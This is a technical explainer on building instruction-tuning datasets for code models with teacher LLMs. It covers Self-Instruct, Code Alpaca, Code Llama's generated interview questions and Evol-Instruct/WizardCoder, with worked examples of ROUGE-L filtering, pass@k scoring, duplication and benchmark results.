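# Generating instruction data for code models with a teacher model: quality, diversity and duplication

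## Instruction tuning a code model on a teacher's data

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests. It starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a very large body of text, much of which is source code if the model is a code model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. After "Write a function that reverses a string", it may produce the function or more exercises, because such a sentence often appears in a list of exercises. Instruction tuning trains the model on thousands of requests paired with answers until an answer becomes the likely continuation.

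The text that states the task is the *instruction*, the answer is the *response*, and the two together make one *instance*. Programmers can write instances but mostly don't. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 open datasets for code. It gives a GPT model as the source of both instructions and responses for eight of them, and a human source for only one, which uses changes that programmers committed to GitHub. A language model that writes instances is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

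### From a seed to a training step

Take an invented case. Someone building a dataset has a short list of example tasks, the *seeds*, and one of them reads "Return the second-largest number in a list." The builder puts a few seeds into a prompt and asks the teacher for a new task. The teacher writes this instruction:

> Write a Python function `price_gap(prices)` that returns the difference between the two highest distinct prices in a list, or 0 if the list has fewer than two distinct prices.

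In a second call, the teacher answers its own instruction:

```python
def price_gap(prices):
    distinct = sorted(set(prices), reverse=True)
    if len(distinct) < 2:
        return 0
    return distinct[0] - distinct[1]
```

The student then learns from the pair by supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction again, now on the response. Write $x$ for the instruction, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response and $\theta$ for the student's weights. The loss on this instance is

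$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the student gives the token `set` a probability of 0.20 after `sorted(`. That position adds −ln 0.20, about 1.61, to the sum. The training program computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Next time the probability might be 0.25 and the contribution 1.39. In practice, each update averages over a batch of instances, and training often passes through the whole dataset more than once.

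The instruction usually serves only as context, so the student isn't trained to invent tasks. It is trained to reproduce the teacher's exact wording, so a different program that works just as well would still incur a loss. Training doesn't involve running the code.

### Why use a teacher

Developers use a teacher model to generate instruction data mostly because it is cheap. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a comparison for a much simpler task, labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. People needed about 1,000 minutes and $221 to $300 for 3,000 examples, while GPT-3 produced the same number in 46 minutes for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on the 3,000 human examples reached 88% accuracy, compared with 76% for one trained on 6,000 examples from GPT-3.

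Those numbers are old, come from a weak teacher, and don't concern code. The price gap is probably wider for code, since a programming task with a worked solution takes a person far longer to write than a sentiment label. The quality gap depends on the teacher and on what the builder checks. Code has an advantage here because a builder can run a response to see whether it works. Nadăs and colleagues point out that a teacher prompted with a few examples imitates them, so many of its outputs are identical or nearly identical.

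### How to score the student

The standard measure is *pass@1*, the share of benchmark problems for which one generated program passes all the unit tests. Each unit test is a line or two of code that calls the function on a known input and checks the result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

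Their general measure, pass@$k$, counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts passes. Simply drawing $k$ programs gives a noisy figure, so they draw $n \geq k$ per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

For $k = 1$ the bracket reduces to $c/n$, the fraction of correct programs. Many later papers generate only one program per problem, with the model choosing its most probable token at each step.

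**HumanEval**, from the same paper, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives a function's name, arguments and description, and the model writes the body. One problem counts for 0.6 points. Papers on training data regularly report gains of about two points, which is three or four problems. If the 164 problems were a random sample from a larger population, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 3.8 points. Comparing two students on the same problems is somewhat more precise, but a two-point difference is still weak evidence when each student was trained only once.

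MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short, beginner-level Python tasks. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) gives the usual split as 500 problems for testing, 374 for training, and the rest for validation and prompts. HumanEval and MBPP both have stricter versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, whose extra tests catch programs that fail only on unusual inputs. According to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HumanEval+ adds 754 tests per problem on average, and MBPP+ keeps 378 tasks, repairs ambiguous descriptions and adds about 104 tests to each task.

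BigCodeBench's tasks require calls to many different software libraries, which makes them closer to everyday programming than a puzzle about lists. LiveCodeBench collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each appeared. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. This guards against *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems or near-copies in the training data.

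### Three ways a dataset can be bad

The loss has no term for correctness, so training pushes the student towards a wrong answer just as hard as towards a right one. If we delete `set` from the response above, so that the second line reads `sorted(prices, reverse=True)`, the program still looks competent, but for the prices 9, 9 and 4 it returns 0 instead of 5.

A dataset can be correct and free of duplicates but still cover only a narrow range of tasks. For example, 20,000 correct instances could all ask for different single functions on lists and strings, with none that reads a file, queries a database or repairs someone else's program. Checking the answers more carefully or deleting copies wouldn't add the missing kinds of task. In *Combinatorial Synthesis*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that prompting a teacher to expand existing tasks is inherently limited in this way, because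 the new tasks vary the wording but keep the logical structure of the seeds.

*Repeated instances.* The teacher later writes "Given a list of exam scores, return the difference between the two highest different scores, or 0 if there are not two," which is the `price_gap` task with different nouns. Training averages the loss over all $N$ instances, so an instance that appears verbatim $m$ times has weight $m/N$ instead of $1/N$. A reworded copy has roughly the same effect, to the extent that it changes the student's parameters in the same direction. If the number of training updates is fixed, each repetition also replaces a different instance the student could have seen.

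Duplication and narrow coverage can occur separately, and they need different fixes. A dataset can cover a wide range of tasks and still contain forty versions of one of them. Removing every duplicate can also leave a dataset that covers only a narrow range of tasks.

### What "generalisation" can mean

Everyone wants the student to do well on tasks it has not seen. Papers mean quite different things by that.

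The most modest meaning is new problems of the same kind, such as other short Python tasks for a student that learned from short Python tasks. Even here, the choice of benchmark can change which dataset looks better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, LLaMA3-8B, on several datasets after filtering out overlaps with HumanEval. The student scored 65.9% on HumanEval when trained on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct and 56.7% when trained on Code-Feedback. Code-Feedback gave the better score on BigCodeBench, 27.0% against 21.8%, and by a smaller margin on LiveCodeBench, 14.8% against 13.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some HumanEval material.

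A more demanding meaning is transfer to other tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, writing tests or changing several files in a large project. In SWE-bench Pro, for example, the model receives a real codebase and must produce a change that resolves a stated issue. A student that scores well on writing single functions may still be unable to do this.

HumanEval and MBPP test only Python. HumanEval-X extends the HumanEval problems to other languages, and in *The Capability Frontier* (2026) the best single model's score ranges from 97.4% in Python to 91.3% in Go. The drop is small, but these are frontier models and popular languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that handle rare languages through metaprogramming, writing programs that generate the required code. This is real competence, but a good score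 achieved this way need not mean that knowledge of one language has carried over to another.

### From Self-Instruct to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on selected code helped before anyone used a teacher. Chen and colleagues (2021) trained Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model, on GitHub files, and it solved 28.8% of HumanEval. Further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised this to 37.7%, about 15 more problems.

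Self-Instruct, published at the end of 2022, uses a language model to grow a dataset from a short seed list. Code Alpaca applied the method to programming in 2023, with 20,000 instances. In the same year, WizardCoder used Evol-Instruct, in which a teacher rewrites instructions into harder ones, and Magicoder introduced OSS-Instruct, which gives the teacher snippets of open-source code as seeds. By 2024 instances were plentiful, and attention moved to choosing among them. Wang and colleagues gathered 2.5 million, and a model trained on 40,000 well-chosen ones beat models trained on each of the larger datasets they tried, as measured on LiveCodeBench.

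The form of the teacher's response changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with smaller students fine-tuned on R1's output. In that output, a long passage of working precedes the answer. Developers also turned to reinforcement learning on problems with tests, in which the student writes its own attempts, a computer runs them, and the training program raises the probability of attempts that pass. For this method, the teacher has to supply a solvable instruction and reliable tests instead of a response for the student to copy. Datasets from the earlier period often have no tests.

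The same concerns about data apply to reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open code model, on several sets of 5,000 problems. The model initially scored 16.2% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. Training on KodCode, an earlier teacher-made dataset, raised the score to 22.8%, about the same as the 22.6% from TACO, a collection of real problems. Their own method, which breaks seed problems into elements and has a teacher recombine them, raised it to 25.4%. Since the sets were the same size, the difference came from the instructions and their tests. JetBrains' *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter open model for which reinforcement learning went "from a short final stage to the main part of training". The company first filtered every source, because open data often contained broken tests, answers that no program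 could verify, and tasks that were too easy or impossible for the model.

### Where small models and benchmarks stand in late 2026

HumanEval and MBPP no longer separate the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, puts frontier models at 95% or more on both and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. LiveCodeBench is becoming saturated too. In June, *BenchEvolver* (2026) counted 57 of 80 hard problems from its latest version, v6, as saturated by frontier models. That version has 1,055 problems and stops at April 2025, so it can't cleanly test a model trained on later data. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, calls these benchmarks "legacy anchors", useful for little beyond comparison with earlier work. Models have more room to improve on BigCodeBench. *Vibe Coding* gives frontier scores of around 60%, against 97% for people, while *The Capability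 Frontier* gives only 35.8% for the best model. The two papers' scores probably differ because BigCodeBench comes as a full set and a harder subset.

The older benchmarks still show differences between small open models, though not always the important ones. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, ran five of them under one protocol, with long reasoning turned off in models that had it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from the description alone. The last column covers the 175 problems that LiveCodeBench added in v6.

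| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench, newest 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.8 | 60.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.8 | 66.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8 | 66.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.5 | 72.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.6 | 70.9 | 53.1 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B score equally well on both of the easier benchmarks but differ by 16 points on the contest problems. An experiment on training data that reports only HumanEval scores could miss a difference that large.

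Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scores 90.3% on LiveCodeBench v6 and 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro. The model writes out long reasoning by default, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the 90.3% and the 53.1% in the table, although the two figures come from different problem sets and settings. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* ranks the model first among 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. According to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), the newer Inkling 2 Mini beats it on most published coding benchmarks, but in the first independent test of real coding work, Inkling 2 Mini read the code and didn't edit any files.

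Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found something similar with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter open model, to which a frontier model delegated tasks. In one study, the pair completed 12 of 15 tasks in one arrangement and 14 of 15 in another. In a later study, with different tasks and strict output-format rules, they completed none of 45. Some failures in the later trials, which also included a second small model, had little to do with programming ability. Of 36 programs rejected only because a model had renamed parameters, 19 passed the hidden tests without changes.

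## Generating instructions from a short seed list with Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct works by having a language model continue a list of tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, such as sorting a list or writing a recommendation letter. Their teacher was GPT-3, a base model. Their student was the same GPT-3, hence the "self" in the name. Builders of code datasets usually take a stronger model as the teacher and keep the loop:

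```text
pool = 175 human-written tasks
until the pool is large enough:
    show the teacher 8 instructions from the pool
        (6 human-written, 2 generated earlier)
    the teacher continues the list with new instructions
    for each new instruction:
        discard it if it breaks a simple rule (length, banned words)
        discard it if its ROUGE-L score with any instruction
            in the pool is 0.7 or more
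        the teacher writes an input, if the task needs one,
            and a response
        discard repeated or contradictory instances
        add the new task to the pool
```

The prompt for new instructions consists of the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", eight numbered instructions, and then "Task 9:" with nothing after it. GPT-3 writes a ninth task and continues the list.

A second prompt, with worked examples from the seeds, gets the teacher to write the input and the response. For classification tasks, the teacher instead names the possible labels first and then writes an input for each. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first, it produced lopsided data, such as mostly grammatical sentences for a task about detecting grammar errors. A builder who wants tasks such as "Does this program contain a bug?" could easily run into the same problem.

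### How much of the output was valid

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. A revised version of *Self-Instruct* (2022) reports that generating them cost about $600.

One author then checked 200 random instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the response was correct in 58%. 54% of the instances met all three criteria, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, roughly 38,000 instances had at least one fault.

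The audit covered all kinds of tasks and was probably too lenient on code. The paper marks one response as fully valid even though its code would fail when run. The response answers a request for a random password with a Python function that generates six random capital letters, but the code never imports the `random` module it uses. A reader can miss that error, but running the code would reveal it. Other responses were code where none belonged. GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a Python class that has a `getSalary` method.

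Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The untuned model had mostly rambled and failed to stop, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer and end it, which wrong responses can teach about as well as right ones. Correct responses helped further. When the team had the best general-purpose model of the time rewrite every response, a model trained on the new responses did 10% better in a human evaluation on 252 other tasks. In the same evaluation, going from 16,000 to 52,000 instructions added little.

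All these figures come from using a 2020 base model as the teacher. A current teacher would make far fewer mistakes, so the 54% shouldn't be used to predict its error rate.

### What ROUGE-L measures

The duplicate filter depends on ROUGE-L, a score originally made for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. Take two instructions of $m$ and $n$ words. Let $L$ be the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

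$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The score is 1 for identical instructions and 0 for instructions with no word in common. Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a Python function to reverse a string", which has eight words. The table shows how the filter would treat four new candidates.

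| Candidate | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L | Filter | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function to reverse a list | 7 | 0.875 | discards | no |
| Write a Python function to parse a date | 6 | 0.75 | discards | no |
| Write a Python function to reverse a string and include a docstring with two short examples | 8 | 0.67 | keeps | yes, plus documentation |
| Create a program that returns text backwards | 1 | 0.13 | keeps | yes |

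The filter gets all four wrong, although one could defend the first decision because the Python expression `x[::-1]` reverses both strings and lists. Parsing a date is unrelated to reversing a string, but the filter discards it because both instructions contain "Write a Python function to" and the article "a". This error is probably more common with code than with general tasks, since programming instructions are short and often open with the same words. Removing the stock opening before computing the score can reduce it. "Reverse a string" and "parse a date" then share one word out of three and score 0.33.

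The last two rows are harder to fix. In the third, the candidate contains the whole old instruction but passes because it is twice as long. The fourth restates an old task in new words, which no score based on shared words can detect. Longer instructions can also pass with little rewording. Changing five words in a 16-word instruction, about the average length in the GPT-3 data, lowers its score against the original to 0.69.

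This also affects how to read the evidence that Self-Instruct produces new tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that more than half of the generated instructions scored below 0.3 against their closest seed. Their wording was new, but the same test would also count a reworded version of an existing task, such as "returns text backwards", as new.

### Code Alpaca

Sahil Chaudhary built Code Alpaca in 2023 by using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 20,000 instances from 21 seeds for less than $200. Chaudhary reused the software from Stanford Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset of 52,000 instances, and lists only two changes to the generation process: the seeds are all programming tasks, and the prompt specifies code generation, editing and optimization.

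Stanford Alpaca had already simplified Self-Instruct. Its teacher was instruction-tuned, so the prompt could state requirements instead of relying on examples alone. The notes titled *Code Alpaca* reproduce the programming version of this prompt, which requires the teacher to write 20 diverse tasks at once, avoid repeating verbs, and mix questions with commands. The teacher writes the instruction, input and response in one completion.

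The Stanford script also chooses its examples differently from the original method, putting three seeds in each prompt and never reusing generated tasks as examples. Generated tasks stay in the pool only for the ROUGE-L comparison. Each call to the teacher can add at most 16 tasks, so if Chaudhary kept these settings, 20,000 instances took at least 1,250 calls, and more counting discarded tasks. But 21 seeds make only 1,330 sets of three, so the same examples must have appeared in many prompts. The original method chooses six seeds from 175, which allows about 37 billion sets.

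The script has filters that suit a general chatbot much better than a code model. It discards any instruction containing "file", "graph", "map", "plot" or "image", because a text-only model can't open a file or draw a picture. In a programming dataset, this rule would exclude "Read a CSV file" and "Find the shortest path in a graph". The script also discards every instruction that starts with "Write a program". Chaudhary doesn't mention removing these rules. None of the first 90 instructions in *CodeAlpaca 20k*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, breaks them, which suggests that they stayed in place.

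The same opening rows include near-duplicates that passed the ROUGE-L filter. "Write a function that checks if a give [sic] number is even or odd" and "Write an algorithm in Python to determine if a number is even or odd" score 0.59, and their responses are the same function except for the variable's name. Two other instructions, one to remove spaces and one to remove whitespace, score 0.48, and both responses join the result of Python's `split()`. Code Alpaca's documentation describes each of its 20,000 instructions as unique, but only their text is unique, since some ask for the same task.

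Some of the responses are wrong. A Swift program for the number of days in a month returns 3 for May. A function meant to find the largest difference between any two numbers in a list only subtracts each number from the next one and keeps the largest result. For 1, 5 and 9, it returns 4 instead of 8. But it returns the correct answer, 14, for the dataset's own example of 5, 3, 17, 11 and 9, so running a response once on the example input is a weak check.

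Generating many tasks in one completion causes another kind of error. One response contains a function that prints prime numbers, then a line of dashes and "11. Instruction:", the beginning of the next task. The Stanford script splits the completion at three hash signs, but here the teacher typed dashes, so it missed the boundary. A student trained on this row learns to follow its answer with a new exercise, which instruction tuning should prevent. The script also ends each completion at the characters "20." to prevent a twentieth task. A response containing the number 20.5 would therefore break off there, and the script would keep the fragment.

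### Code Llama's interview questions

Later in 2023, Meta used a version of the method without seeds and took more care over the responses. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) prompted Llama 2 70B, a general language model, for 50 programming interview questions at a time. They asked for diverse subjects and told the model to "make sure no two questions are alike". It produced 62,000 questions, and removing exact duplicates left about 52,000.

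So about 16% of the questions were word-for-word repeats, despite the instruction. A model can follow that instruction only within a single call, because it has no access to its output from other calls. The team did not remove reworded questions at this step, so the share of repeated tasks was probably higher, possibly much higher.

For each remaining question, the smaller Code Llama 7B wrote a set of unit tests and ten solutions. The solution prompt included just one of the tests, which helps to catch programs that fit only that example. The team ran all ten solutions and kept the first that passed. This left about 14,000 questions with tests and a solution. The test step removed 38,000 questions, nearly four times as many as exact deduplication did.

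Passing the tests was good evidence of correctness but not proof, because the same model wrote the tests and the solutions and could misread a question the same way in both. The method also favours easy questions, because a question too hard for the 7-billion-parameter model would have no passing solution among the ten and would be dropped. The team chose the small model anyway because generating ten solutions with it was more efficient than generating fewer with the 34-billion-parameter version for the same amount of compute.

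Rozière and colleagues trained student models on a large amount of other data, with and without these 14,000 instances. The table gives the models' scores on MBPP with either three worked examples in the prompt or none.

| Student | Prompt | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | three examples | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| 7B | no examples | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| 13B | three examples | 46.2% | 49.4% |
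| 13B | no examples | 20.4% | 40.2% |

Most of the 20-point gain must come from following the required format. The prompt without examples required the code to be between two markers, and students that hadn't seen the generated data sometimes failed to put it there. When the prompt included three examples that showed the format, the same student gained 3.2 points.

In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter Python version of Code Llama on 15,000 generated instructions, using the same prompts. Its HumanEval score rose from 53.7% to 62.2% (14 more problems solved), and its MBPP score rose from 56.2% to 61.2%. This is better evidence that a small generated dataset can improve performance on short Python tasks. However, the starting model had no instruction tuning, so some of the gain may again come from learning the format.

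### Choosing the settings

The seeds largely determine what kinds of task the teacher writes. *Self-Instruct* recommends a varied list and notes that seeds with code in their answers also guide the teacher in writing code. If the student is meant to learn to repair programs or process files, the list should include such tasks.

Using more examples per prompt allows more combinations, but each call costs more. Including generated tasks lets the loop move away from the seeds, but it can also put invalid examples into later prompts. If 8% of generated instructions aren't valid tasks, as in the GPT-3 audit, a prompt with two generated instructions has about a 15% chance of containing at least one invalid example. Stanford Alpaca avoids this by using only seeds, which makes its prompts less varied.

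*Temperature* controls how often the teacher departs from its most probable next token. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.7$ they become 0.88 and 0.12, and at $T = 1.5$ they become 0.72 and 0.28. Raising the temperature gives more varied instructions but also more nonsense, and in code a single wrong token can break the program.

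It therefore makes sense to sample instructions at a higher temperature than responses. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used 0.7 for instructions, with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, and 0 for responses. The Stanford script generates both in one completion, so it has to use the same temperature for both, which it sets to 1.0.

The cut-off determines how much of the teacher's output is discarded. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) found in *SEDI-INSTRUCT* that Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, discarding 58%. The discarded share rises as the pool grows, because each new instruction can match more existing ones. They raised the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.85, which reduced the discards to about 20%, and needed 36% fewer calls to the teacher for the same 10,000 instructions.

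A looser cut-off lets in instructions that are more alike. To limit the harm, SeDi-Instruct sorts the instructions into 16 clusters and builds each training batch from one instruction per cluster, so that similar instructions rarely fall into the same update. During the process, it also replaces seeds whose generated instructions the filter often discards. The new seeds come from batches that produce a large gradient, which strongly changes the student's weights.

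Kim and colleagues report that a student based on Llama-3-8B was 5.2% more accurate with their method than with Self-Instruct, but its average over their four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% matches the mean of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the student's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. None of the four benchmarks tests programming. The comparison also changes the cut-off, the batches and the seeds together, so it can't show that a cut-off of 0.85 is better. But it suggests that a builder can discard much less without an obvious loss on general tasks.

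Their seed scores are more relevant to code. A seed's score is the share of instructions generated from it that survived the filter. Sorting a list and writing a regular expression both scored 0.62, compared with 0.81 for describing how a stereotype can cause harm. The scores are rough, since every seed in a prompt gets equal credit for the result. The gap could mean that technical seeds lead to fewer distinct tasks, or just that technical instructions share more stock phrases. Either way, a dataset made entirely of programming tasks will probably lose more to the filter than a general one.

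The waste matters more when responses are long. Kim and colleagues paid $1.50 per million tokens. At 200 tokens per instance, the 14,000 discarded ones would cost about $4. If the teacher wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, they would cost about $210 at the same price. Most of that expense is avoidable because ROUGE-L is computed only on the instructions, so a builder can generate and filter those before paying for any responses.

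## Making instructions harder with Evol-Instruct

Evol-Instruct starts from a finished dataset. A teacher model rewrites each instruction, usually to make it harder, and then answers it. Self-Instruct also generates new tasks, but has no step that makes them harder than the old ones. One pass over all the instructions is an *evolution round*, and each later round rewrites the instructions produced by the previous one.

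### Rewriting in depth and in breadth

A team at Microsoft introduced Evol-Instruct for general chatbots in *WizardLM* (2023). They started with Stanford Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds of rewriting with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, which produced 250,000 instructions. In each round, their program picked one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction.

Five of these prompts are for rewriting *in depth*, which means making the same task harder. The teacher adds a constraint, deepens the question, makes it more concrete, requires more reasoning steps, or complicates the input with material such as code or XML. The prompts call for a version that is only "a bit harder", and most allow 10 to 20 extra words. The team wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm generalisation.

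The sixth prompt, for rewriting *in breadth*, is a request for a completely new instruction that is rarer than the old one but in the same domain and of similar length and difficulty.

Rewriting sometimes fails, so the program discards a new instruction in four cases:

- the teacher judges that it adds nothing to the old one;
- the response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words;
- the response consists only of punctuation and very common words;
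- the instruction repeats phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The old instruction then returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. None of the four rules checks whether a response is correct, so a wrong program with a confident explanation would pass.

### The version for code

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted the method to programming. Their prompt asks the teacher to "increase the difficulty of the given programming test question a bit" and suggests one of five ways to do it:

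- add a new requirement in about ten words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one;
- add reasoning steps if the problem needs only a few;
- supply a piece of faulty code as misdirection;
- set stricter limits on running time or memory, though not often.

This version has no prompt for rewriting in breadth. The following invented example takes one simple task through three rounds.

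| Round | Method | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | seed | Write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. |
| 1 | new requirement | Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. |
| 2 | stricter limits | Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. Read the list only once and don't sort it. |
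| 3 | faulty code | The round 2 text, followed by: "For reference, here is the body of the loop: `if x > first: first, second = x, first`." |

The faulty loop updates `second` only when it finds a new maximum. For the list 4, 9, 7 it returns 4 instead of 7. A correct response to the last instruction is:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    first = second = None
    for x in numbers:
        if first is None or x > first:
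            first, second = x, first
        elif x != first and (second is None or x > second):
            second = x
    return second
```

The same program also answers the instructions from rounds 1 and 2. The instruction has become harder to read and satisfy, but if the student is trained on all three rounds, its training data could contain this function three times.

Luo and colleagues do train on all the rounds together. Their procedure is roughly this:

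```text
data = 20,000 Code Alpaca instances
current = the instructions in data
repeat:
    the teacher rewrites every instruction in current
    the teacher answers every rewritten instruction
    add the new instances to data
    fine-tune the base model on data
    stop if its score on the development set falls
```

The development set consists of about 400 MBPP problems from outside the test split. The builder can use it to see when further evolution has stopped helping, which requires one training run per round. The scores are fairly imprecise, because with 400 problems a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a small fall could be chance. The set also favors data that helps with short Python tasks, so a builder who wants the student to repair programs should include repair tasks in it.

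GPT-3.5 wrote the evolved instructions and their responses. The score peaked after three rounds on both the development set and HumanEval. By then the Code Alpaca seeds had grown to about 78,000 instances.

### What WizardCoder achieved in 2023

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, StarCoder and the Python version of Code Llama, for 200 updates of 512 instances each. The table gives pass@1 in percent, which for the WizardCoder models is estimated from 200 programs per problem.

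| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 57.3 | 51.8 |
| Code Llama Python 34B | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 71.5 | 61.2 |

These were the best results for open code models at the time. Given one attempt per problem, WizardCoder 34B solved 73.2% of HumanEval, the same as its teacher. Most seeds and benchmarks then centred on Python, but WizardCoder 15B also beat StarCoder by 5 to 18 points in all eight other languages the team tested. The gain was smaller on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, where the score rose from 26.0% to 29.2%. On the problems that use the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the score fell from 29.5% to 24.9%.

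To estimate how much of this comes from evolution rather than instruction tuning in general, we can compare WizardCoder with Meta's student, the same 34-billion-parameter model tuned on 15,000 generated instructions without evolution. WizardCoder scored nine points higher on HumanEval and exactly the same on MBPP. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and teachers, but it suggests that the advantage of harder instructions depends a lot on the benchmark.

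The scores are now outdated. WizardCoder 34B reached 64.6% on HumanEval+, about 18 points less than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model from 2024.

### Choosing a model to do the rewriting

Luo and colleagues repeated the process with a stronger and a weaker evolving model. These HumanEval scores come from one program per problem.

| Evolving model | StarCoder 15B as student | Code Llama 34B as student |
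|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| Code Llama Instruct 34B | 55.5 | 70.1 |

GPT-4 was far better at programming than GPT-3.5, but students trained on its data solved only four more problems in one case and one more in the other. Code Llama's data did worse. The model answered its own evolved instructions poorly, so the team fine-tuned it on Code Alpaca and used that version to write the responses. These were probably still worse than GPT-3.5's, which is a likely reason the data did worse.

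Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, separated evolving the instructions from writing the responses. Either a small or a large model evolved the Code Alpaca instructions for one round, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all the responses. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, using six student models.

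The small evolver's data gave the higher HumanEval score in nine of the twelve comparisons. Its average advantage was 2.9 points for Llama and 0.4 points for Qwen, the latter less than one problem. All the Llama results came from a single pair of datasets, so a lucky sample could have affected every student. But the team also generated new Llama datasets at six temperatures and trained one student on each. The 8-billion-parameter evolver's data gave the higher HumanEval score all six times, by 1.2 to 5.5 points.

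Their explanation is that a large model follows the rewriting prompt more closely and gives its most probable token a higher probability, so its rewrites vary less. A judge model also rated the small models' instructions as harder. I would not conclude from two model families that small models are generally better at evolving instructions.

Builders can still apply this result by using a cheap model to rewrite the instructions and a more expensive one to write the responses.

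### Does difficulty cause the gain?

Luo and colleagues attribute WizardCoder's improvement mainly to the complexity of the evolved instructions. To rule out the larger dataset as the cause, they trained separate students, each on about the same number of instances from a single round of evolution.

| Round used alone | Instances | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seeds) | 20,000 | 45.7 | 75 |
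| 1 | 18,800 | 56.1 | 92 |
| 2 | 19,700 | 53.0 | 87 |
| 3 | 19,300 | 54.3 | 89 |
| 4 | 19,000 | 51.2 | 84 |

Every evolved round scores higher than the seeds, so the number of instances can't explain the gain. Length can't fully explain it either, because the seeds scored 44.5 and round 1 scored 51.8 with 2.3 million training tokens each. But complexity doesn't explain the pattern well, since the whole improvement comes in the first round and three further rounds of added difficulty bring no further improvement. The later differences amount to only a few problems and could be noise.

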